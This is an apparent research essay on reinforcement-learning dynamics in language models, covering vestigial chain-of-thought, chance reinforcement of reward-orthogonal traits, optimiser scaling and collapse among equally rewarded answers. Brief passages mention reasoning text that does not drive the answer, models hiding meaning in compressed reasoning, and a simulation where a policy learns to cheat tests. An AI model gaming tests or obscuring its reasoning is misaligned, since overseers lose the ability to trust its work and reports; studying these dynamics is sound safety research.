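Reasoning models write working text, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that much of this text can be a leftover of training that no longer helps the model, like an organ that only an animal's ancestors needed. The essay uses an experiment by Andy Arditi and colleagues, in which a model approves or rejects loan applications and earns reward for following a rule it has not been told, such as approving Canadians and rejecting Americans.

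At the start of training, the model writes reasoning and a recommendation for each application. By chance, some responses approve a Canadian and earn a high reward. Their reasoning may concern income or employment and never mention Canada, but the update makes the whole response more likely, including the irrelevant reasoning.

Over many updates the model also learns the rule. It can apply the rule in its written reasoning or internally, in the single pass through the network that produces the recommendation. At first, written reasoning that mentions nationality correlates with correct answers, so training reinforces it. Once the network can apply the rule internally just as well, responses with and without the written reasoning earn the same reward. Training then favours neither, and the model keeps the mixture it had reached by that point.

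Arditi tested this account by making the trained model give its recommendation with no chain of thought. With its usual reasoning, the model followed the hidden rule in 99.5% of cases. Without it, the model did so in 73.6% of cases under the original instructions and 81.3% under instructions that asked only for a recommendation. Arditi concludes that the network can largely follow the rule without the reasoning, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. This may overstate how well the network does without the reasoning. If guessing would follow the rule half the time, the model kept only about 48% to 63% of its advantage over guessing, so the written reasoning may still have contributed.

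Arditi and colleagues also varied the hidden rule and measured how often the model mentioned the relevant attribute before and after training. Mentions tended to increase if they had originally correlated with correct answers, and to decrease if they had correlated with wrong ones. For example, under a rule that approved only applicants with negative net income, a model that mentioned income would usually draw the sensible conclusion and get the answer wrong. Responses that ignored or downplayed income did better, so training favoured them, even though leaving out the deciding factor doesn't help apply the rule.

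One reader of the essay guessed that training would eliminate most useless text if developers penalised length heavily, rewarded only outcomes, and examined the model on inputs like those it had trained on. The author agreed that a length penalty would probably work, but noted that it technically supervises the reasoning process. The author advised against it because it would reward a model for packing hidden meaning into fewer words, and because leftover reasoning can preserve evidence of how the model used to approach a problem.

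Of the reader's conditions, the length penalty would contribute most to removing unnecessary text, because it gives every unnecessary sentence a negative expected covariance with advantage. An outcome-only reward doesn't select against such text, since a correct answer gets the same score after ten words of reasoning or a thousand. A penalty on the length of the whole response would also select against a courteous closing line, which adds tokens without helping to pass tests.

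Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested the idea more broadly. They cut a model's reasoning short at each token, made it answer immediately, and measured how far the probability of its original answer changed. They used the average change as a score for how much the answer depends on the reasoning. They then trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on 40 types of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. During training, the score fell on 19 of the 40 types and ended below 0.1 on 18. On some puzzles, the trained model's reasoning had a low score and an outside reader could learn little about the answer from it. Training the same model to answer those puzzles directly gave similar or better accuracy.

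These results show that reinforcement learning often leaves text that contributes little to the answer, at least on puzzles a model can solve without written working. They don't show how the text arose. Yu and colleagues suggest that it could be an after-the-fact explanation or an incidental by-product of training. The models were already able to write chains of thought before training. On puzzles where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, the answers came to depend more on the reasoning.

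### Alice and Bob

In a more controlled experiment, *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck et al., 2026) deliberately linked a name to useful behaviour and then rewarded only the behaviour. The experiment used Gemma 3 1B, which has about a billion parameters, and multiple-choice science questions. Each question began with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", and the questions under the two labels were identical.

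The experiment began with fine-tuning the model on 1,500 example responses from two characters. "Alice" correctly answers questions labeled A and refuses questions labeled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. Every response starts with the character's name. After this stage, the model introduced itself as Alice about half the time and as Bob otherwise, regardless of the question's label.

Barzdukas and colleagues then trained the model with GRPO on 480 questions, all with label A. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of the name. Averaged over five random seeds, the probability of Alice still rose to 1. Accuracy increased from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to 0 under label B. The model could still have answered the questions under label B, but it now responded as Alice, who refuses them. When the researchers trained on label B instead, the model came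 to respond as Bob, and accuracy under label A fell to 0.

The name comes before the answer, so training also reinforces the name itself. Suppose the names are equally common, Alice is right 60% of the time under label A, Bob never is, and all questions are equally hard. The expected covariance between the name Alice and advantage is then about 0.29. In the runs' batches of 32 groups of eight, a reward-orthogonal trait present in half the rollouts would typically have a covariance of about 0.03 by chance, in a random direction. The covariance for Alice is nearly ten times as large and always favours that name.

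Accuracy under label A rose by only about half, although it should roughly double if the share of Alice responses doubles. The researchers traced this shortfall to always choosing the model's most probable next token during evaluation, which exaggerated small imbalances between the characters before training. In preliminary tests with ordinary random sampling, accuracy doubled from 0.30 to 0.60.

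The pattern held in three other models. In the largest, Gemma 3 27B, accuracy rose from 46.4% to 91.8% under the trained label and fell from 44.3% to zero under the other. The pattern also held when the characters had no names. In that version, one character reasons in English and answers correctly only under label A, and the other reasons in Chinese and answers correctly only under label B. After training on label B alone, with rewards only for correct answers, the model reasoned in Chinese on 95% of label A questions, up from 40%. Its accuracy on label A questions fell from 55% to 11%.

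Barzdukas and colleagues built the link into the model before reinforcement learning began. No lucky batch joined Alice to correct answers under label A, since the fine-tuning examples did so every time. The experiment therefore shows that GRPO can carry an unrewarded trait to nearly every response, including responses to prompts outside the training set, once a strong link exists. It gives no estimate of how often chance creates such links in ordinary training. (The paper's mathematical model also covers equally rewarded characters, among which the more common one gains on the others.)

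Training may affect a model's courtesy mainly through associations the model learned in pretraining. Rewarding careful code could make the model more patient if its pretraining text tends to pair such code with patient explanation, or less patient if expert programmers in that text are often brusque. Developers could measure the direction of the effect before training by comparing the courtesy of successful and unsuccessful responses to each prompt.

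### Skinner's pigeons

Psychologists have debated whether something similar happens in animals. In 1948, B. F. Skinner reported giving hungry pigeons food at regular intervals, regardless of what they did. Most of the birds developed odd routines, such as turning in circles or swinging their heads from side to side, which Skinner called "superstition". In his account, the food reinforced whatever a bird happened to be doing when it was fed, which made the bird more likely to be doing the same thing when the next food came.

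J. E. R. Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated Skinner's experiment in 1971 and recorded what the birds did at each moment between feedings. The behaviour was more regular than his account implied. Most of the birds pecked shortly before food was due and did other things earlier in the interval. They concluded that much of the behaviour came from tendencies pigeons already have when they expect food, and that accidental reinforcement explained it poorly.

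Skinner's pigeons got food whatever they did, whereas GRPO reinforces nothing in a group with equal rewards. But the dispute suggests a way to check whether a trait spread by chance. If a useless trait spreads in one training run and shrinks in another that differs only in its random seed, a chance association could explain both. If it spreads in every run, as Alice did, the more likely cause is a link that the model had before training.

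## How chance credit adds up over many steps

If someone tosses a fair coin 10,000 times, the share of heads will be very close to 50%, but the number of heads will typically differ from the number of tails by about 100. Chance credit adds up the same way. As training goes on, the average push on a reward-orthogonal trait gets closer to zero, but how common the trait becomes depends on the sum of the pushes, which tends to move further from zero.

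### A random walk in the logit

Each batch pushes the trait's logit up or down by η times a chance covariance. Whatever happened in earlier batches, the next push has an expected value of zero, so the products of pushes from different batches average to zero and the variances simply add. If every group has mixed rewards and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, one push has variance η²p(1−p)/N. After n steps, the logit has a standard deviation, or spread, of

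$$\text{spread} = \eta\,\sqrt{\frac{n\,p(1-p)}{N}}$$

The formula treats p as roughly constant, which is reasonable while the spread is small. Suppose η is 0.1, each batch has 512 rollouts, and half of all responses end with the courteous line. The spread is 0.07 logits, or 1.7 percentage points, after 1,000 steps. After 10,000 steps, about the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, it is 0.22 logits, or 5.5 points. After a typical run of that length, between 44% and 56% of responses would end with the line. If only 41% of groups had mixed rewards, the spread after 10,000 steps would fall to 0.14 logits.

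Some traits move much further than is typical. Among 10,000 independent traits that all start at 50%, the one that moves furthest would end up about four standard deviations from its starting point, at roughly 30% or 70%. This change is lasting, unlike the largest chance correlation in a single batch.

The result is proportional to η, and the value of 0.1 is an assumption.

| Logit step size η | Spread after 1,000 steps | Spread after 10,000 steps |
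|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.007 logits | 0.02 logits |
| 0.1 | 0.07 logits | 0.22 logits |
| 1 | 0.7 logits | 2.2 logits |

(The last entry is slightly too high, because pushes get smaller as a trait moves away from 50%. The true spread is just under 2.)

A published run gives a rough idea of η for one trait, correctness. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Python problems, and its accuracy on held-out problems rose from 12.8% to 20.8% in 1,410 steps, a gain of 0.58 logits. If half the groups had mixed rewards, the covariance between correctness and advantage would have been about 0.2, which puts η near 0.002. With an η that small, chance would move a trait at 50% by only about 0.1 percentage points in 10,000 steps. But η could be much larger for courtesy, because a closing line is probably far easier to change than the many skills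 needed to write correct code.

*Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, 2021) describes training with small batches as a series of small, mostly random steps, in which the noise cancels over time and the parameters gradually move in the direction of steepest descent. An irrelevant trait has no direction of steepest descent, so only the random steps remain, and nothing in the reward returns the trait to its starting point.

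### When a real effect overtakes chance

Selection adds up faster than chance because its pushes all point the same way. If the true correlation between a trait and advantage is ρ, the expected covariance is ρ√(p(1−p)), and selection moves the logit by ηnρ√(p(1−p)) in n steps. Dividing this by the random spread gives ρ√(nN), which reaches 1 when

$$n = \frac{1}{N\rho^2}$$

This result doesn't depend on the step size or the trait's frequency. With 512 rollouts per batch, the effect of a 0.01 correlation exceeds that of chance after about 20 steps. If half of the responses are courteous and half of all responses pass, a correlation of 0.01 means that courteous responses pass 50.5% of the time and the others 49.5%. No developer would notice that difference in one batch.

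The next table follows this example with η = 0.1, holding the difference in pass rates at one percentage point and the overall pass rate at 50%.

| Steps | Frequency of courtesy from selection alone | Random spread |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50.2% | 0.2 points |
| 1,000 | 62% | 1.7 points |
| 10,000 | 94% | 5.5 points |

What matters is the total number of rollouts, nN. Selection overtakes chance after about 1/ρ² rollouts, however the trainer divides them into batches. A run of 10,000 steps with 512 rollouts each produces 5.12 million rollouts, so chance has the larger effect only if the true correlation is below 0.00044. (Unanimous groups don't count towards the total.)

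Even a slight effect on reward is therefore enough to end a trait's exact orthogonality to it. Rad and colleagues describe a similar "knife-edge" for a grader whose verdicts carry no information about correctness. The directed part of the update vanishes for such a grader, but returns as soon as the grader is slightly better or worse than chance. In the training software they used, a response that exceeds the token limit gets a reward of zero, and a courteous closing line adds tokens. If this lowered the pass rate of courteous responses by just 0.05 percentage points, the correlation would be about −0.0005, and selection against courtesy would have a larger effect than chance after about 7,800 steps.

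When a long run changes a trait that seems unrelated to the reward, a weak, unnoticed correlation between the two is often a better explanation than accumulated luck. Luck is more plausible if the change is small or the run was short.

### The comparison with genetic drift

The Wright–Fisher model is a standard model in population genetics of change by chance alone. Each generation consists of a fixed number of gene copies, drawn at random with replacement from the previous generation. A variant's frequency p drifts slightly up or down at random each generation, with a standard deviation proportional to √(p(1−p)). Eventually the variant either disappears or reaches fixation, meaning that it has replaced every alternative. Without new mutations, either outcome is permanent.

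Rad and colleagues carry this model over to GRPO. They compare the expected update to natural selection and the error from sampling only G rollouts to genetic drift. The gap between what the model sampled and its probabilities, averaged over G rollouts, has covariance

$$\frac{1}{G}\left(\mathrm{diag}(\mathbf p)-\mathbf p\mathbf p^{\top}\right)$$

where **p** is the list of probabilities of the model's possible behaviours. For a single trait, this is p(1−p)/G, the same as in the Wright–Fisher model. They then use the square root of this matrix as the size of the noise in the probabilities themselves.

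For the plain softmax update, that last step leaves out a factor. The covariance describes the noise in the *logits*. A change in a logit changes the probability by p(1−p) times as much, so the noise in p is proportional to

$$p(1-p)\times\sqrt{p(1-p)} = \left[p(1-p)\right]^{3/2}$$

The formula for the directed part of the update in *Rate or Fate?* does include the extra factor. In *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) likewise finds that the plain update gives an action's logit a noise variance of η²p(1−p) when each step uses one sample and rewards have a variance of 1.

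Both kinds of noise vanish at 0 and 1, but they shrink at very different rates on the way there.

| Trait frequency | Wright–Fisher noise, relative to 50% | Plain softmax noise, relative to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 60% | 22% |
| 99% | 20% | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | 6% | 0.03% |

In the example with η = 0.1 and 512 rollouts, courtesy at 50% has the same noise per step as a gene in a population of about 819,000 copies. The standard diffusion formula implies that such a gene would take 1.1 million generations, on average, to disappear or take over the population. After 1.1 million training steps, however, the courteous line would typically still appear in between 13% and 87% of responses. Chance alone would take more than ten million steps to produce a spread as wide as the distance from 50% to 99%.

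Two theoretical results support the conclusion that plain updates slow down near the extremes. Lattimore proves that, in a continuous-time version of the algorithm with a step size of at most 1, the probability that an action's logit ever falls below −ln(n/δ) in n steps is at most δ. The bound is loose, since it allows a logit of −13.8 for 10,000 steps and δ = 1%, but its magnitude grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. *Small steps no more* (2025) considers an extreme case in which the model samples the same action at every step. Even then, the combined probability of all other actions falls no faster than about 1/t after t steps, because each update is scaled by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the sampled action, and so shrinks as p approaches 1.

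The same paper proves that plain softmax updates with any constant step size eventually settle on the action with the highest average reward. The proof assumes that no two actions have the same average reward, so it doesn't cover reward-orthogonal traits. Under these updates, a slightly harmful behaviour can become common by luck, but the better one keeps reappearing in samples and eventually replaces it, although the theorem doesn't limit how long this takes. This is another difference from genetics, where drift in a small population can permanently fix a slightly harmful variant.

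The Wright–Fisher noise does fit another algorithm, the *natural policy gradient*. It divides the update by p(1−p), the Fisher information of the choice, so that the size of a change in behaviour doesn't depend on how the parameters represent it. This cancels one factor of p(1−p), which leaves noise in p proportional to √(p(1−p)), as in genetics. According to *Small steps no more*, a policy trained this way can settle on a single action and never sample another. An irrelevant trait could then reach fixation much as a gene does. Language-model training with GRPO doesn't normally divide by p(1−p), although the Adam optimiser does something partly similar.

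### Why noise lowers a strong trait on average

A random walk that leaves the logit unchanged on average can still change the average frequency. Suppose courtesy starts at a frequency of 99%, a logit of 4.6. If chance raises the logit by 1 in one run and lowers it by 1 in another, the frequencies become 99.6% and 97.3%. The second run loses more than the first gains, so the average falls to 98.5%. If the logits are normally distributed across runs, the average frequency is 98.4% for a standard deviation of 1 and 95.6% for a standard deviation of 2, while the median stays at 99% in both cases.

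This happens because the curve that turns logits into frequencies flattens near 100%, so a rise in logits adds less to the frequency than an equal fall removes. Near zero the effect is reversed, and a spread of 1 logit raises the average frequency of a trait at 1% to 1.6%. Noise therefore pulls average frequencies towards 50%.

The effect appears as a separate term in Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*. They study a choice between two actions with noisy rewards under the natural policy gradient. Expanding the change in the first action's probability x to second order in the learning rate α gives an expected change per step of

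$$\alpha\,x(1-x)(r_1-r_2)+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}(1-2x)\,m$$

Here r₁ and r₂ are the average rewards, and m is a positive quantity that grows with the noise in the rewards. They call the first term selection and the second "mutations", after a similar term in Motoo Kimura's equation for gene frequencies. When two variants mutate into each other at equal rates, the more common one loses more copies than it gains, so its frequency falls towards 50%. In reinforcement learning, no behaviour turns into another, and the second term comes entirely from the curvature of the function that converts logits into probabilities.

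For the plain update, the corresponding term is ½(η²/N)[p(1−p)]²(1−2p), which is almost zero when p is near 0 or 1. At a frequency of 99%, with η = 0.1 and 512 rollouts, the logit spreads by only 0.04 in 10,000 steps. The share of responses without the courteous line would rise from 1% to about 1.001% on average. A spread of 1 logit would take about 5 million steps. The curvature effect can matter for a strong trait only if something other than the trait's own chance correlation moves its logit, or if the optimiser enlarges the pushes.

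This expansion also conflicts with the finding that natural policy gradients can lock in. Fabbricatore and Palyulin conclude that large learning rates push the policy away from always choosing one action, whereas *Small steps no more* reports that the policy can get stuck there. The expansion assumes small changes in the logit, but under the natural policy gradient, sampling an action with probability x changes the logit by α times the reward divided by x. With α = 0.01 and a reward of 1, sampling an action that has a 1% probability changes the logit by 1. The expansion is therefore least reliable when an action's probability is close to 0 or 1, which is where lock-in occurs.

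### Shared control and control by prompt

All these calculations assume that one logit controls courtesy on every prompt. A network could instead learn separate tendencies for different prompts. In the extreme case, only a prompt's own rollouts, eight per visit, would affect courtesy on that prompt. The effect of a true correlation of 0.01 would then exceed that of chance only after 1,250 visits to the same prompt. Most runs visit a prompt only a few times, so chance would determine the direction of nearly all prompt-specific changes.

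The changes would also be small, because the trainer averages over the whole batch. In a batch of 64 groups, each prompt's own group supplies only 1/64 of the update. With η still at 0.1, one visit to a prompt would typically move its logit by 0.0003, compared with 0.0022 per step for the shared logit. Courtesy would become more common on some prompts and less common on others, with almost no effect on its overall frequency.

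Many traits probably lie between the extremes. If the network controlled courtesy separately for ten equally common kinds of task, each of the ten logits would spread by 0.07 in 10,000 steps instead of 0.22. The drift from a correlation of 0.01 would exceed the spread from chance after about 200 steps instead of 20.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) measures how far credit spreads from one response to another. It takes the gradient of each response's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters, and uses the dot product of two gradients as the strength of the coupling between their responses. If an update reinforces one response, the log-probability of the other rises or falls in proportion to this dot product. The paper measures coupling between correct solutions to mathematics problems from a model with 7 billion parameters, after another model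 had sorted the solutions by method. Coupling was much more positive between solutions that used the same method than between solutions that used different methods, where it was weak or negative.

Credit can therefore spread between responses that share a trait a human reader would recognise. Researchers could test whether a single mechanism controls courtesy across prompts by computing the same dot products for courteous responses to different prompts, then subtracting the coupling that any two responses to those prompts have. Consistently positive values would suggest that it does.

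Coupling also lets chance move a trait that barely varies. Suppose courtesy appears in 99% of rollouts, and its logit shifts by a fifth of every change in the logits of 25 unrelated traits, each of which appears in 50% of rollouts. Over 10,000 steps, these shifts add up to a spread of 0.22 logits, five times the 0.04 that comes from chance credit to courtesy itself. Over a long run, a stable trait may therefore change mainly because of chance changes in other traits.

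### Reused batches and reused prompts

Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so some trainers make several updates on each batch. The later updates repeat the chance correlations of the first. Hilton and colleagues note that, when batches are very small, making several passes over the same data just has the same effect as changing the learning rate. Four passes, for example, act roughly like one pass with four times the step size.

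Using each batch for four updates makes the random walk spread further than using a fresh batch each time. Four independent pushes partly cancel, so their total has only twice the spread of one push, while four repeated pushes all point the same way and have four times the spread. In a run of 10,000 updates, with four on each of 2,500 batches, the spread for courtesy at 50% is 0.44 logits, compared with 0.22 if every update had a fresh batch. Selection makes the same progress in both runs, so with reused batches it takes four times as many updates to overtake chance. Clipping may limit the effect by blocking some of the later updates on each batch.

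If the batch is instead split into smaller parts, with one update on each, every rollout counts only once. Four updates on 128 rollouts each, with η unchanged, still have a combined spread about four times that of a single update on all 512. But they also produce four times as much selection, so selection still takes the same number of rollouts to overtake chance.

Reusing old prompts is safer than reusing old rollouts, because the model writes new responses with new chance correlations. But a limited set of prompts creates a lasting bias. Suppose courtesy helps slightly on some prompts and hurts slightly on others, so that its true correlation with advantage averages zero over all possible prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between prompts. Over the 10,239 training prompts in Rad and colleagues' experiment, the average would typically differ from zero by about 0.001. This chance imbalance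 in the chosen prompts would push courtesy in the same direction on every pass through the data. With 512 rollouts per batch, the cumulative push would exceed the effect of sampling luck after about 2,000 steps. The push counts as selection, although a different set of prompts could have reversed it.

### The Adam optimiser

The random-walk formula assumes plain gradient steps. With these steps, quadrupling the batch halves the spread for a given number of steps. Most language-model training uses Adam, an optimiser that keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and divides it by the root mean square of that parameter's recent gradients. When the gradient is mostly noise, the divisor is about the size of the noise, so a larger batch shrinks both by the same factor.

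Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, work this out for RMSprop, a simpler relative of Adam that doesn't average the gradient in the numerator. They assume that the average gradient g stays constant and that noise of standard deviation σ dominates it. With learning rate λ, a parameter's total movement after n steps is approximately normal:

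$$\theta_n-\theta_0 \;\sim\; \mathcal N\!\left(\frac{n\lambda}{\sigma}\,g,\; n\lambda^2\right)$$

The variance, nλ², doesn't depend on σ, so the random walk is equally wide for every batch size. Quadrupling the batch halves σ, which doubles the directed movement from selection, nλg/σ. This movement equals the random spread, λ√n, when n = (σ/g)², which for a single trait is again 1/(Nρ²). Adam therefore changes how far chance moves a trait in a given number of steps, but not the number of rollouts after which selection overtakes chance.

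Developers who enlarge the batch usually change the learning rate too. For plain gradient descent, a common rule is to raise it in proportion to batch size. For RMSprop and Adam, Malladi and colleagues derive a rule that raises it in proportion to the square root of batch size, and they report experiments on vision and language models that support this rule. The next table shows the effect of quadrupling the batch while keeping the total number of rollouts fixed, which cuts the number of steps to a quarter.

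| Optimiser | Learning rate | Random spread | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | Unchanged | One quarter | One quarter |
| Plain gradient descent | Four times higher | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Adam, noisy gradients | Unchanged | One half | One half |
| Adam, noisy gradients | Twice as high | Unchanged | Unchanged |

A larger batch therefore gives no protection to a developer who follows the usual rule, unless the run also uses more rollouts in total. If the developer instead keeps the learning rate the same, the spread falls, but the model also learns useful traits more slowly.

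Hilton and colleagues tested the square-root rule in reinforcement learning on 16 video games. They reduced the number of game copies running in parallel from 256 to 1 and adjusted Adam's learning rate and several other settings to match. The average normalised final score differed by only 0.052 between the largest and smallest batches, and the learning-rate adjustment mattered most. This is good evidence that the rule preserves performance, but they didn't measure any behaviour that didn't affect the score.

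Hilton and colleagues explain that Adam's divisor shrinks with the square root of batch size only while the batch is well below a critical size, at which the gradient's signal and noise are about equal. In much larger batches, the signal sets the divisor, and more rollouts do reduce the random walk. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) adds that Adam often averages squared gradients over roughly a thousand steps, so the divisor may lag behind sudden changes in the noise. Such a lag brings Adam closer to plain gradient descent.

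Adam rescales updates for each parameter, not for each trait. If the parameters that control courtesy also carry a strong, consistent signal about writing correct code, that signal sets the divisor, and a larger batch reduces the noise in courtesy as usual. If those parameters carry mostly noise, Adam keeps the random steps large even with a larger batch. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) finds in a simplified mathematical model that the best scaling rule can differ between directions with different ratios of curvature to noise. A learning rate that suits the rewarded behaviour may therefore be too high for directions that don't affect the reward.

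With plain updates, unanimous groups reduce the random walk in irrelevant traits. Adam restores much of the lost step size because its divisor shrinks along with the gradients when most groups are unanimous.

Adam may also weaken the slowdown in drift near 0 and 1. A trait at 99% has a small gradient because it rarely varies. If some parameters affected only that trait, Adam would divide their small gradients by an equally small number, and the trait's logit would take steps about as large as those of a trait at 50%. In the example with 10,000 steps, its spread would be 0.22 logits instead of 0.04. Real parameters affect many traits at once, so the true spread is probably between these two values. Even with a spread of 0.22, the courteous line would typically remain in 98.8% to 99.2% of responses.

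## When equally rewarded alternatives collapse to one

The random walk of the last section depends on the trait having its own logit. If the model instead has a separate logit for each complete answer, the choice among equally correct answers to a prompt is no longer a neutral walk, even though they all earn the same reward. As long as the model sometimes fails, every correct answer has a positive advantage, and training reinforces each one in proportion to how often the model samples it. An answer that becomes more likely than the other correct answers therefore receives more reinforcement, and its lead grows.

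### How a lead grows

Let $p_i$ be the probability of answer i and s the total probability of the correct answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without GRPO's division, a correct answer has an average advantage of 1 − s and a wrong one −s. Answer i makes up an average share $p_i$ of the rollouts, so one step moves its logit by $\eta p_i(1-s)$ on average if it is correct and by $-\eta p_i s$ if it is wrong. For two correct answers, this gives

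$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \log\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right] = \eta\,(1-s)\,(p_1-p_2)$$

The next table shows this calculation for one wrong answer and two correct ones, with η = 0.1. In both cases, the first correct answer is three times as common as the second.

| | Wrong answer | First correct answer | Second correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, model mostly fails | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Expected change per step | −0.42 points | +0.34 points | +0.07 points |
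| Probability, model mostly succeeds | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Expected change per step | −0.42 points | +0.43 points | −0.02 points |

While the model mostly fails, both correct answers gain probability and the wrong one loses it. Once the model mostly succeeds, the second correct answer starts to lose probability even though its logit still rises, because the first correct answer's logit rises three times as fast.

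Barzdukas and colleagues prove a general version for a mixture of fixed policies whose weights are a softmax of learnable logits, trained by following the exact gradient in continuous time. If the policies' average rewards are not all equal, the weight of every policy with less than the highest reward goes to zero, and between any two policies that share the highest reward, the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller strictly increases. Geodesic gives a short proof from the formula above. The log of this ratio changes at a rate equal to the gap between the two probabilities times their shared advantage, and both factors stay positive.

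The proposition leaves out sampling, so two policies that start exactly equal stay equal forever. It also doesn't say how far the ratio grows.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, derive a similar formula for GRPO. The log-ratio grows by an average of $\eta A^+ G(p_1-p_2)$ per step, where $A^+$ is the advantage shared by all correct answers in a group. They conclude that the divergence accelerates as the gap widens. But $A^+$ is constant in their formula, while in practice it shrinks as success rises and is zero in a group with no failures. A lead therefore grows fastest while the model is still learning the task, and slowly afterwards.

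### How chance picks the leader

If several correct answers start out equally likely, some will soon be sampled more often than others. Three equally likely answers can't appear equally often among eight correct rollouts, and among nine they do so only 8.5% of the time. Lochab and colleagues prove that unequal counts are certain to occur eventually, and they compare the result to a Pólya urn. In this model, someone draws a coloured ball at random from an urn, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, so early draws have a lasting effect on the mix of colours.

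The urn comparison understates the collapse under GRPO. In the standard urn, each colour's expected share never changes. If the urn starts with one red and one blue ball, red's share settles at a value equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither colour takes over completely. But under the softmax update, the leader's share of the correct answers rises on average as long as the model still makes mistakes.

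Lochab and colleagues tested the process in a toy problem with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, and a softmax policy whose probabilities they could read off exactly. They trained the policy with GRPO for 300 steps from each of three starting points, with five random seeds for each. When the correct outputs' initial probabilities were in the ratio 4:2:1 or 1.5:1.2:1, the one that started out most likely came to dominate in every run. When the three started equal, one output still came to dominate in every run, but which one varied across seeds. One output dominated in three runs, and the other two in one run each.

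The collapse was still incomplete within 300 steps. The entropy among correct outputs fell to about 16% of its maximum from the 4:2:1 start and about 32% from the 1.5:1.2:1 start. If the other two outputs split the rest evenly, the leading output had about 96% and 91% of the correct probability, respectively.

Lochab and colleagues attribute the winner in the equal case to whichever output was over-represented in the first batch. That is probably too simple, since a second batch can easily reverse a tiny lead. Lattimore analyses this early phase more closely, for two actions whose average rewards differ by a very small amount Δ, alongside many clearly worse ones. While the policy abandons the worse actions, the log-lead Z of the better action approximately follows

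$$dZ = \left[\Delta + \tanh(Z/2)\right]du + \sqrt{\eta}\,dW$$

Here W is a continuous random walk, and u is a rescaled time that advances at the rate ηs(1−s), where s is the combined probability of the two good actions. The term tanh(Z/2) is the difference between their probabilities divided by s. It has the same sign as Z, so it increases the lead of whichever action is more probable.

While Z is small, it is roughly normal with mean $2(e^{u/2}-1)\Delta$ and variance $\eta(e^u-1)$. The effect of the real difference Δ and the accumulated luck both grow like $e^{u/2}$, so if √η is well above Δ, luck determines which alternative wins. Earlier luck has more time to grow, so half of the final variance comes from before u reaches 0.69, which can include many batches.

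In Lattimore's words, the policy "picks a winner" at random. If there are enough actions and the step size is above a fixed multiple of Δ², where Δ is the difference in reward between the two best actions, the slightly worse one has a fixed chance of staying ahead for the whole run. The number of actions required grows with the logarithm of the run's length. The theorem requires a small difference in reward, but setting Δ to zero in the approximation makes the two actions symmetric. The harmful effect did not appear in the same way in an experiment with only three actions, which suggests that a worse action needs many bad alternatives at the start to keep its lead.

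In July 2026, Geodesic published simulations of a policy trained with RLOO to choose among three actions, two of which earned the same high reward and one a lower reward. Every run started with the two good actions equally likely. With large batches, a low learning rate and many steps, the runs ended with fairly similar policies. With small batches, a high learning rate and fewer steps, the final policies varied much more, and in many runs one good action became dominant. Because the comparison changed all three settings at once, it doesn't isolate the effect of batch size.

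Geodesic also simulated unequal rewards. An honest method of completing tasks earned 0.8 on average, because it worked on 80% of them, and a method of cheating the tests earned 1. If cheating was rare at first, the exact gradient led the policy to the honest method, and cheating took over only after much more training. With sampling, some runs from the same starting point found the cheat early and learned it instead. In this model, a better-rewarded alternative can therefore stay rare for a long time, but unlike an equally rewarded one, it eventually takes over.

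### How complete the collapse is

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) state the strongest result, in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*. Their policy chooses among K good actions with reward 1 and one bad action with reward 0, each with its own logit. They claim that with a small enough step size and no KL penalty, both REINFORCE and GRPO end with probability 1 on a single good action.

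GRPO seems to collapse equally rewarded answers to one. The algorithm skips groups with equal rewards, and in groups with mixed rewards the expected update favours the leading answer. Mixed groups become rarer as the bad answer disappears, but they keep occurring, so the lead grows without limit. The collapse is slow, because once one answer dominates, the expected update reduces the runner-up's probability only tenfold for every hundredfold fall in the failure rate.

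The claim for REINFORCE looks too strong. Dang and colleagues use a version without a baseline, which reinforces every correct sample even when the model never fails. Suppose only two good actions remain, with probabilities p and 1 − p. Sampling the first raises its log-odds over the second by 2η(1−p), and sampling the second lowers them by 2ηp. The expected change is zero, so the log-odds are a martingale, and a martingale with bounded steps can't diverge in one direction. Each action must therefore keep regaining the lead, though at longer and longer intervals, because the average step is very small when one action dominates. A bad action with a small remaining probability adds a slight push towards the leader, but by a rough calculation this push fades too quickly to make the lead permanent.

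The proof has a small error. If u is the leader's gain in one step, the proof shows that $e^u$ averages more than 1 and takes this to imply that $e^{-u}$ averages less than 1, but in a fair game both averages exceed 1. The practical conclusion changes little, because late in training the policy would still be close to a single action most of the time.

Once an answer's probability falls below 1/G, recovery becomes slow and depends on luck, unless training on other prompts happens to revive the same method. An answer with a probability of 1% appears in 7.7% of groups of eight, and one with a probability of 0.1% appears in about one group in 125. Lochab and colleagues argue that an answer well below 1/G can't recover, because the model rarely samples it. But a softmax probability never reaches zero, and the answer still receives credit whenever it appears in a mixed group.

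### Separate and joint control of courtesy

Whether any of this applies to the courteous line depends on how the network controls it. Let q be the trait's frequency and s the success rate, with p reserved for the probabilities of whole answers. Suppose that courtesy and correctness are independent at first.

If the network has separate logits for courtesy and correctness, the collapse argument does not apply. Courteous and curt responses then have the same average advantage, so the expected update to the courtesy logit is zero for all values of q and s, and the logit changes only by a random walk.

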